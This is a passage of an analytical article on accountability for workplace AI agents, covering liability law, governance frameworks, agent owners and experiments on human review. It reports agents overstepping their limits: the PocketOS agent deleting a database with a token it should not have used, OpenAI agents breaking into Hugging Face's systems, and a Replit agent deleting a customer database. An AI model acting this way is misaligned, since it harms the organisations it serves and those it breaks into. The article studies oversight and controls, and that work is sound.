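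The law does seem narrow, because it doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't before. A claimant still needs a ground for suing, such as the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis of the bill. Suppose a car rental company had lost $10,000 in the PocketOS deletion and sued PocketOS in California. PocketOS couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own initiative, as Crane's account says it did. It could still point to Railway's missing confirmation step and ask the court to assign part of the fault to Railway.

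The law treats the vendor and the company using the agent alike. Its wording isn't limited to companies, so an employee who used an AI agent could in theory be a defendant, though a claimant would normally prefer to sue someone with more money.

#### Hacking and the federal bills

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. Intent is hard to prove when a company didn't know what its agent was doing. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI attributed such behaviour to models using "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks.

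The AI Agent Accountability Act would lower that barrier. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

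Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says that he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, "announced" the bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they have introduced it. Either way, it is still some way from becoming law. The hearing the day before ended without agreement on next steps, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. If the bill passed, it wouldn't cover most mistakes at work. No hacking was involved when the retailer sent false refunds or the electronics company posted the wrong price. PocketOS would be a borderline case, because the agent used a valid token that belonged to the company whose data it deleted.

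The earlier AI LEAD Act is broader. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed it in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue when one causes harm. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The comparison is easier to accept for a chatbot that harms a child than for an office agent that follows a bad instruction, because a toy car doesn't act on instructions from the company that owns it.

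#### Lawsuits against vendors

Two lawsuits against OpenAI follow from the autumn's reports of agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Dickinson Wright describes one in which a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is suing under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. In the other, Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

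Neither case is likely to settle who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so no separate deployer could share the blame.

Two other cases are closer to the ordinary relationship between vendor and customer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with the claim that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, can be liable for discrimination as the employer's "agent". The word has its legal meaning here, and the alleged agent is Workday itself, which screens applicants on an employer's behalf, not its software. If the theory succeeds, a vendor that takes over part of a customer's decisions could be liable to the people those decisions affect.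 So far the courts have decided only that the claims can proceed.

#### The European rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive places more responsibility on the vendor. According to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*, a defective AI system can lead to strict liability if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A vendor could no longer defend itself just by showing that it had tested the agent thoroughly.

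However, the directive protects only individuals, and only against certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It excludes data used for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its database, and a shopper whose order an agent wrongly cancelled has probably suffered only a financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover either. Agent Liability EU, citing *Moffatt*, says that the deployer rather than the model provider is liable for an agent's mistakes. That is a fair guess for most business errors, but too confident as a general rule.

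Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These organisations must follow the system's instructions for use, monitor how it works and keep its logs. The article doesn't entitle injured customers to compensation. An agent that emails customers about refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

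The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Whether Article 26 already binds a deployer depends on whether that delay became law. Once the duties apply, a company that uses AI to screen applicants will have to assign oversight of the system to specific people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

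## The case for assigning responsibility before the agent runs

Some people would answer the Wharton question with "it depends". They think each person should be responsible for what they could have decided or stopped, so a careless prompt is the user's fault and an impossible deadline is the manager's. Press accounts of the survey don't list such an answer.

Supporters of this view want companies to decide who is in charge of an agent before it runs, because "it depends" is a poor rule if people only work out the details after 18,000 customers have received false refund emails. "Every agent is owned by a person," Wiles says in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, and she expects that person to be responsible if the agent does something wrong. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, told ITPro, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." She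 is describing an agent owner, a named person the company puts in charge of an agent in advance, with the power to change or stop it.

Wilczek of Basware, who ties accountability to ownership of the process, divides responsibility more finely than Wiles. Suppose a sales director owns an agent that proposes refunds, and a clerk approves one for $9,000 that should have been $90. Under Wiles's rule, the director is responsible. Under Wilczek's, the clerk is responsible for approving the refund if the clerk had enough time and information to notice the error, and the director is responsible for letting one clerk approve $9,000. A company can follow both rules by making the director accountable for explaining the loss and accepting that the clerk may be partly to blame.

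National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* places responsibility on the employee who deployed the agent for the task. But it also advises employers to decide who will supervise each agent and what that supervision involves. A company that takes this advice could easily choose a supervisor other than the employee who deployed the agent.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Each can say, often truthfully, that they only gave advice or that the result would have been the same without them.

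Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance they couldn't have helped. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that person may have known very little. He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, because that lets every individual off. Wilczek's rule for invoices is close to Thompson's approach to governments.

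Using an AI agent involves more parties, because one company may build the model, another the agent and a third the system the agent works in. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance on agents, warns that having so many parties diffuses accountability.

Suppose four people each have an independent 50% chance of catching a faulty instruction. All four will miss it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). When that happens, each can say that any of the other three could have prevented the mistake, but this is equally true of all four, so it excuses none of them. Discussing what went wrong can still take a long time, and an agent owner gives the company someone to lead that discussion.

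### Owners, limits, approvals and logs

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the first version of the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

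IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for, product teams build and test them, security staff protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. These groups are too broad for anyone to know whom to call about a wrong price. A case study from PwC Singapore, where three agents draft internal reports together, is more specific. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the system and for making sure people oversee it. The technology risk team advises on controls, the AI Factory builds and monitors the system, and the people who use the drafts check them first.

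The AI Factory also watches for changes to the underlying model, so users don't have to. This is sensible because a new model can produce different results from the same instruction, and ordinary users can't tell when the model has changed. But PwC's system only writes drafts. An agent that posts prices or sends emails also needs limits on what it may do on its own.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that the company should record each delegation. If a marketing employee may offer discounts of up to 20%, their agent should have the same limit. The shop's software has to enforce that limit, because a model may not follow a written instruction, as happened to the founder of PocketOS.

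The company can require a person's approval for costly or irreversible actions. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. If the retailer had required approval for every message, someone would have had to approve all 18,000 emails. Approving the wording and the list of recipients once, before the agent sends anything, would be more practical. According to IMDA, the Chinese technology company Tencent similarly lets its coding agent read files freely but requires permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for only one session.

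Some companies add such steps after something has gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that after outages on Amazon's retail site, an Amazon executive named Treadwell wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the site. KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations require people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, recommends writing down who owns the outcomes before giving an agent more to do.

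An approval step doesn't help if the approver agrees to everything. Hvizdalova told ITPro that if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, the step is probably a rubber stamp. IMDA likewise suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take. These are useful warning signs, but a high approval rate may only mean that the agent is usually right. If an agent is right 990 times out of 1,000, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its proposals, just one percentage point less than someone who approves them all without reading them. A better test is to add 20 deliberate errors to the queue each month, blocked from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer catches.

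Logs let a company work out afterwards who did what. For a price change, a useful entry would record the instruction, who wrote it, the old and new prices, the limit in force at the time and who approved the change. The company could then settle most of the facts in a few minutes instead of relying on memory, since people tend to remember their own part favorably.

### Working through the 85% discount

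The electronics company's pricing mistake shows how this would work in practice. Walter's account, as Entrepreneur retells it from Bloomberg, gives only an outline: a faulty prompt led to three hours of 85% discounts and more than 700 orders.

The remaining details of this example are assumptions. The device normally costs $1,000, and the employee wanted to take 15% off but wrote a prompt that set the price at 15% *of* the normal one. The manager had allowed the employee to use the agent for live prices, the risk team had set no limits, and the vendor sold a general-purpose agent. Exactly 700 orders arrived at a steady rate, and the company honoured them all. Each device sold for $150 instead of the intended $850, so the company lost $700 an order.

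On those assumptions, any of the four could have prevented most or all of the loss:

| Who | What they could have done | Orders at the wrong price | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Nothing | 700 | $490,000 |
| User | Preview the price before posting it | 0 | $0 |
| User | Look at the product page after five minutes and correct it | About 19 | About $13,600 |
| Manager | Insist on a trial with a $20 cable first | 700, for the cable at $3 instead of $17 | $9,800 |
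| Risk team | Set an alarm for 30 orders in an hour | 30 | $21,000 |
| Risk team | Block price cuts of more than 40% until a second person confirms | 0 | $0 |
| Vendor | Make the agent ask for confirmation of very large price changes | 0 | $0 |

The user's options were the easiest. A price of $150 for a $1,000 device is hard to miss, and checking it takes a few seconds. This assumes the agent could show its prices before posting them, and that the user had permission to change them back.

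The manager's responsibility depends on what the manager knew. If the manager asked for the agent and wanted every price changed by noon, the lack of a trial is mainly the manager's fault. If the employee connected the agent to the shop without telling anyone, the manager is responsible only for failing to notice. The public account doesn't mention the manager.

A block on large price cuts would have caught the mistake whatever its cause, even if an employee had typed the wrong number. It would also take little time. Suppose the agent changes 2,000 prices a week and 2% of those changes cut the price by more than 40%. Confirming those 40 cuts at a minute each would take 40 minutes, while confirming all 2,000 changes would take more than 33 hours. The case against the risk team therefore looks quite strong, provided setting such limits was its job and it knew about the agent.

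The vendor has the best excuse, because it couldn't know whether the company meant to clear its stock at 85% off. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, told ITPro that a vendor may share responsibility for a defect, but that a company which lets an agent into its own systems can't simply blame the vendor for the result. Even so, a vendor can make a dangerous action harder to take by accident. After an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, chief executive Amjad Masad said the company had added new safeguards (Fortune, 2025). If the pricing agent came with a confirmation step and the electronics company turned that step off, the vendor had done its part.

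If the company had made the manager the agent owner, the manager would have had to get the price corrected, warn customer service and explain the error to the executives, whoever was to blame. The employee would answer for not looking at the price, and the risk team for not setting a block. But if the risk team had set a block and the manager had demanded its removal for a weekend sale, most of the blame would move to the manager. The company would still have to find out what happened, but someone would already have the job of doing so.

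### How many organisations have these controls

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries between 17 July and 19 August 2026. About 1,600 were top executives, and the rest were senior government officials. All worked at organisations that use agents, and 41% of these organisations let agents make or approve important business decisions.

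Almost all of them, 99%, had experienced an issue or near miss with an agent in the past year. That figure includes wrong actions that a control blocked before they had any effect. EY didn't measure severity, so a bank whose limit stopped one odd payment counts the same as a company that lost its database. The figure is a good reason to decide in advance who handles mistakes, but a company can't use it to estimate how much damage to expect.

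About 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% had live monitoring of most or all of their agents. So at least 13% can stop an agent at once but don't monitor most of their agents live, and they may learn about a mistake from a customer. International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) reports that fewer than half of chief executives said their organisation could shut an agent down immediately. The chief executives may know less about the technology than their colleagues do, or their colleagues may be overconfident about a shutdown process they have never tested.

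Only 6% of organisations reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, a combination EY calls an "agentic chain of control". Among organisations that had seen an agent take a wrong action, 77% of those with the combination said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. Only about 105 organisations had the combination. Even if all of them had seen a wrong action, the margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about ±8 points in a random sample, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

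EY says these are correlations, and other explanations are possible. Organisations with good controls may also have better staff or give their agents easier tasks. The same person reported both the controls and the results, and an executive who is proud of the controls is likely to overrate the results. The real gap could also be larger than reported, because an organisation that can't detect mistakes may believe it stopped them all. EY sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in companies wanting more controls.

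The 6% group was also more willing to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior approval (54% against 33%). This fits the idea that companies can safely give agents more freedom once they can catch and reverse mistakes, but it could equally mean that these executives are confident in general. Since EY's definition doesn't require a named owner, the comparison is evidence about controls and provides little evidence about whether naming someone helps.

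### Do agents need new management?

In 2025, 69% of the experts consulted by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group said that holding agents accountable requires new management approaches, and 25% disagreed. Their reasons differ less than their answers. Jai Ganesh of Harman International, who was in the majority, argued that companies must spell out for agents the limits that human workers understand implicitly. For example, a clerk knows not to sell a $1,000 device for $150, even if no rule forbids it.

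Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, saw no need for a radically new approach. He said managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting clear boundaries and monitoring the results. Ganesh would presumably approve of both practices. He and Dias disagree mainly about whether writing down the boundaries in much more detail counts as a new approach.

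Some of the disagreement also comes from the statement's wording, which refers to holding "agentic AI" accountable. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF objected that software can't be accountable for anything. Someone could reject the statement for that reason and still want price limits, logs and a stop button.

Amit Shah of Instalily.ai disagreed most strongly. He thinks people often call for new oversight models to avoid naming one accountable human, and said, "True governance starts with a name, not a framework." He is right that a company can use a framework to avoid accountability, and IMDA's four groups are broad enough to allow that. But naming an owner would not by itself have blocked the wrong price at the electronics company, which sold 700 devices at $150.

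### Responsibility that belongs to nobody

One objection to dividing responsibility is that people relax when they know someone else is also checking. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of errors, but only 60% when a colleague will check the same work. Two such reviewers would miss 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10% for one working alone. Companies can reduce this effect by giving people different things to check. For example, the user might check that the price matches the plan, while the second person checks only the size of the discount.

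Gaps between agents are harder to cover. KPMG reports that 73% of organisations use agents to automate work that spans several functions. In Lichtenberg's example of an invented inventory figure, even if every agent had had a diligent owner, nobody would have owned the chain of orders that followed. Wilczek's idea of owning a process is more useful here than Wiles's idea of owning an agent, because one person would be responsible for ordering from start to finish, including the points where one department's agent relies on another's.

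Assigning responsibility in advance also depends on someone deciding to start the agent. BCG warns that vendors are building agents into their existing products, so organisations acquire them before planning how to manage them. A routine update might add an agent to a customer-service program without any manager asking for it. If the vendor allows it, companies can keep new agent features turned off until someone agrees to take responsibility for them.

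### The owner as scapegoat

The more serious objection is that an agent owner may have the title but no control. Wilczek told ITPro that employees who face a long queue of proposals with little explanation will "just click through" and then take the blame. Naming an owner in advance would then only decide who ends up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Owners are likely to know less about each agent as the number of agents grows. PYMNTS reports that Virgin Voyages went from 50 agents to more than 1,500 in four months. If a company divided 1,500 agents evenly among 30 owners, each would have 50, and spending ten minutes a week on each agent would take more than eight hours. An owner with another full-time job probably wouldn't spend that time, so every agent would have a listed owner who knew little about it.

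An agent's owner may have done nothing wrong when the agent makes a mistake. Arvind Parthasarathi, founder of the company CYGNVS, advises companies to assume that they will have an incident and that no one will clearly be at fault, according to IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026). He says some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes". An owner is still useful because someone has to stop the agent and call the customers, but the company shouldn't assume that the owner is to blame.

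Before launch, companies can test whether an owner has real control by having them stop the agent, reverse one of its actions and narrow its permissions, and timing each task. Suppose the owner can stop the agent only by calling the IT department, which takes four hours to respond. At the retailer's pace of 50 emails a minute, the agent would send another 12,000 in that time. The owner should be responsible for how soon they called, and whoever runs the IT department should be responsible for the four-hour delay.

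## What experiments show about checking and blame

Naming an agent owner in advance helps only if the owner checks the agent's work, and checking helps only if people can spot its mistakes. Those who would hold the user or the manager responsible rely on the same two assumptions. Critics of both answers say blame falls on whoever was closest to the error, even if someone else had more control. Researchers have tested these ideas in experiments, though seldom with agents as independent as the one that sent the retailer's false refund emails.

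### Can people catch an agent's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Suppose the electronics company's pricing agent is about to sell a $1,000 device for $150. Psychologists call it an error of omission if an employee never looks at the price because the agent hasn't reported a problem, and an error of commission if the employee sees the price but approves it because the agent proposed it.

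People with professional training make errors of commission too. Researchers from Lille University Hospital in France and elsewhere studied how doctors react when a language model suggests plausible names for diseases that don't exist. The Japanese technology writer 山下 (2026) reports in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* that 44% of the trainee doctors trusted an invented disease. Looking up the name should have exposed the mistake, as with the lawyers' invented court cases.

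Better AI doesn't necessarily solve this, because people have less reason to check when they expect fewer mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and verify the result. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modelled a similar choice and concluded that people may do worse with a very good algorithm than with a weaker one.

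The earlier example of a $25 check against a $50,000 mistake shows how this can happen. Suppose the employee bears 20% of any damage and a check always catches the mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, the employee's expected share of the damage is $100, so the employee checks, at a cost of $25 per task. If a better agent cuts the chance to 0.1%, the employee's expected share falls to $10, and the employee stops checking. The company then loses an average of $50 per task, twice the $25 that checking cost with the worse agent.

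Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, and spent less time on them. That AI only made recommendations, but someone approving the actions of an agent that is nearly always right faces the same temptation to check less carefully.

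*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures on how many mistakes managers catch. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance, and invited them back about a week later for an experiment. Of the 857 who took part, they analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets.

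Managers who believed an AI tool had drafted the documents caught only 41% of the planted errors on average, and about 30% of the passages they flagged were not planted errors. The catch rate was almost the same when the researchers attributed the same documents to a human employee, so the low rate has more to do with reviewing documents quickly than with AI. Two such managers reviewing the same document independently would still miss about 35% of the errors (0.59 × 0.59).

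These studies leave little doubt that competent people miss many errors, even when checking is their only task. But 20 minutes is a short time to check five documents, and every document contained errors. By contrast, an employee who approves an agent's actions all day may see a serious error once a month, and could easily have stopped looking by then.

Measuring that would require an experiment in a real workplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a large enough one in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. It involved 647 workers, just over half of whom had an AI system, and 680,676 customer chats. The researchers recorded whether customers came back about the same issue within seven days, which they did after 43% of chats. Such outcomes are more useful than customer ratings, which exist for only 17% of the chats.

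A company could test whether people catch a much smaller share of errors when errors are rare by having 100 employees each approve 100 agent actions a day for 20 working days. Half the employees would get one planted error in every 20 actions and the other half one in every 200, and the company would block all planted errors from taking effect. The second group would still see about 500 planted errors in total, enough to detect a large difference.

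### What calling the AI an employee changed

Wiles and her colleagues mainly studied what happens when companies treat AI agents as staff. In their survey, 31% of managers said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. One manager described an agent with a job description and performance targets, "just like anyone else".

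The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted the documents. Some read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest read that it was Alex, a human employee in the same position.

The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of errors the manager caught) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 67%, recall is 40% and the F1 score is 50%. A manager who flagged everything would catch every error but have low precision, and so wouldn't get a high score.

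The table gives the effect of the "AI employee" label compared with the "AI tool" label, in percentage points.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Share of errors caught | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Managers requesting another review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
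| Accountability assigned to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Across all managers, none of the main outcomes changed significantly. The 95% margin of error on the F1 effect is about ±3.7 points, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The results were different for managers whose organisations already had AI agents on an organisation chart. When the AI was labelled an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool", their F1 score fell from 44% to 37%, and the share of errors they caught fell from 37% to 30%. The share who requested another review rose from 50% to 72%. They also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

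These figures are consistent with the tiny effect in the full sample. If 23% of managers lost 6.9 points and the other 77% gained 1.5, the average change would be about −0.4 points.

### Why the subgroup result is weaker

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at organisations with AI agents on a chart, that is only about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label, and some of them never submitted their documents. The effect on the F1 score differed between the two kinds of organisation by 8.4 points, with a 95% margin of ±7.6, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

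The shift in accountability is even less certain. The manager's and the AI's shares each differed between the two kinds of organisation, but only at the 10% significance level. By the usual 5% standard, chance could explain these differences. The evidence for an increase in requests for another review is much stronger, as that result was significant at the 1% level.

Researchers can also divide a sample in many ways, and some divisions will produce an apparent effect by luck. If they made 20 independent comparisons and nothing had a real effect, they would still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level. Researchers guard against this by publishing their plans before they see the data. Bedard (2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) registered this trial in January 2026, days before the main task began. The public entry lists error detection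 and requests for review among the outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't confirm that the team chose this subgroup in advance.

There are still good reasons to take the result seriously. The researchers asked about organisation charts before the experiment, and they had a plausible reason to expect a difference, since "AI employee" means more to someone whose company has one. They also divided managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and found no similar fall in the F1 score. The label "human employee" did not lower scores either.

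Even if the effect is real, organisation charts may not be the reason for it. The researchers randomised the label but not which companies had AI on their charts. The companies that did were larger, and their managers in the study were less senior. An ideal test would randomly choose which departments of a company put an agent on their chart.

The descriptions differed in more than the job title. Managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had only recently started using it, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably trust a system more after six months without trouble. Managers in the tool group also read that they had produced the drafts themselves, whereas ALEX-3 had written its own. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the word "employee". However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers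 did not check his work less carefully.

Later accounts give slightly different figures for the decline. The March 2026 draft gives 16%, as does HCAMag's article on a July version. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？* covers a version with another subtitle and gives 17%. It also reports the researchers' name for the pattern, the "hot potato effect", after the children's game of quickly passing on an object to avoid being left with it. Any figure from 16% to 19% is compatible with the March results, depending on whether the decline is measured by F1 score or by the share of errors caught.

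More seriously, some summaries leave out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers, who identified 18% fewer errors when AI "was framed as an employee". BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the 18% figure. That figure comes from fewer than 200 of the managers, but a reader would naturally assume it applies to all of them. For most managers in the experiment, the framing made no detectable difference.

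On the website of the BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's research arm, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also list damage to professional identity and trust among the randomised experiment's findings. But in the March draft, the evidence for this damage comes from correlations in the survey, and the experiment found no effect on related attitudes such as worry about job security.

Three of the draft's four authors, Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Matthew Kropp, work at the institute. BCG advises companies on introducing AI, so it benefits if executives believe that doing it badly is costly. But the draft is careful, and its abstract clearly states both the restriction and the lack of an effect elsewhere. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, also states the restriction, as does *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a New York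 Times report published in The Star.

### Does being responsible make people check better?

An early experiment suggests that holding people accountable can reduce automation bias. In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants showed less of this bias when the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

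What people are held accountable for probably matters a lot. An employee who must explain every wrong refund has a reason to check refunds. If the same employee is accountable only for the number of emails sent, accountability may well make the checking worse.

Professionals may respond less to being held accountable than volunteers in a laboratory do. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and others, airline pilots flew a simulator with automation that sometimes went wrong. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professional pilots already feel about as responsible as an experimenter can make them feel. Or careful people may tend both to feel responsible and to check, in which case telling a careless pilot to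 feel responsible wouldn't achieve much.

The Wiles experiment is newer but less direct, because it randomised whether the documents were labelled as an AI employee's work, not how responsible managers were for them. In the subgroup, managers who thought an AI employee had drafted the documents took less responsibility and caught fewer errors. That fits the theory that responsibility makes people check. Kropp drew a similar conclusion in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying that employees were essentially getting lazier because they felt they could shift accountability to the technology. But the label may have made managers trust the documents more, which then led them to check less and feel less responsible.

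Wiles doubts that trust explains it, because the same managers asked for more reviews by others. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she told HCAMag. The experiment's design allows a kinder interpretation, because asking for another review was often the right decision. When asking carried no stakes, 98% of managers with the "AI tool" label at companies without AI on a chart did it, so the researchers added a stake. Managers who asked then gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, as most had, and lost three if they had caught more than half.

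Wiles and colleagues also found that, in the subgroup, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers who got this decision right by about 17 percentage points. Many of the extra requests therefore came from people who had reviewed the work poorly and were right to want help. They could still have been trying to shift responsibility, but a company would rather have a poor reviewer ask for a second opinion than approve the work without one.

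By a rough calculation, the additional requests for a second opinion under the "AI employee" label could offset the first reviewer's lower catch rate. This assumes that every second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors and that requests don't depend on how many errors the first reviewer missed. With the "AI tool" label, the first reviewer catches 37% of errors and half the managers ask for a second opinion, so the company catches 0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 49%. With the "AI employee" label, the first reviewer catches 30% and 72% of managers ask for a second opinion, so the company catches 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 49%.

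On these assumptions, calling the AI an employee requires 22 more reviews for every 100 managers but doesn't let more errors through. More errors could still get through if the second reviewer also thinks the AI employee is someone else's responsibility.

The experiments show that accountability can improve checking in some settings, but nobody has established how much it improves people's checking of the AI agents they work with. EY's correlations can't establish this either, because they don't isolate the effect of personal responsibility.

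Researchers could answer the question by randomly assigning responsibility. All managers would review the same agent's work, but half would be told beforehand that they were the agent's named owner and would have to explain any missed errors to a senior colleague. The other half would review it without that duty. The researchers could also vary the time available, since an owner with no time to check may worry more without checking more.

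Judging by the spread of F1 scores in the Wiles experiment, a study would need about 130 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point effect. Small studies that report significant effects tend to overstate them, so planning for an effect half that size would be safer. That would take about 510 managers in each group, which is feasible for a company the size of those in the Wharton survey.

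### Does blame follow control or closeness?

Elish based the idea of the moral crumple zone on famous accidents. Researchers can test it in experiments by changing one detail of an accident and asking people who is to blame.

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame in hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers who shared control, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

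The results support parts of both views. People don't automatically blame whichever human is present, because they can recognise when only the machine made a mistake. But most disputed cases at work involve mistakes on several sides. At PocketOS, for instance, the agent used a token it should have left alone, and the company had left that token where the agent could find it. If people judge such cases as they judge those involving cars, they will blame the human too much relative to the machine.

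But both drivers in these cases could have prevented the death, so the experiment doesn't directly compare someone close to the error with someone who was far away but had more control. In the Wharton question, the risk team is often the one farther away with more control.

People also judge their own responsibility differently from a stranger's. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when they work with an AI than when they work with another person. In the first experiment, participants imagined assessing and approving loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague, then rated themselves from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The effect may arise because a colleague can share the blame, while software can't apologise or lose its job.

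Wiles and colleagues asked real managers a similar question. The managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among several parties. The table shows approximate averages for the full sample.

| Who is accountable | "AI tool" | "AI employee" | "Human employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager who reviewed the documents | 59 | 58 | 56 |
| The manager's team | 21 | 19 | 33 |
| The AI system | 14 | 17 | 0 |
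| The organisation's leaders | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Managers took about three points more responsibility with an AI tool than with a human employee. The loan researchers predicted a difference in this direction, but it is within the margin of error. When Alex was human, the points that might have gone to the AI mostly went to the team, presumably because Alex was part of it.

These managers could divide accountability, which the Wharton respondents apparently could not do, and they assigned more than half of it to themselves. But they were the last people to check the documents, and they might have assigned themselves much less if an agent had acted without asking for their approval.

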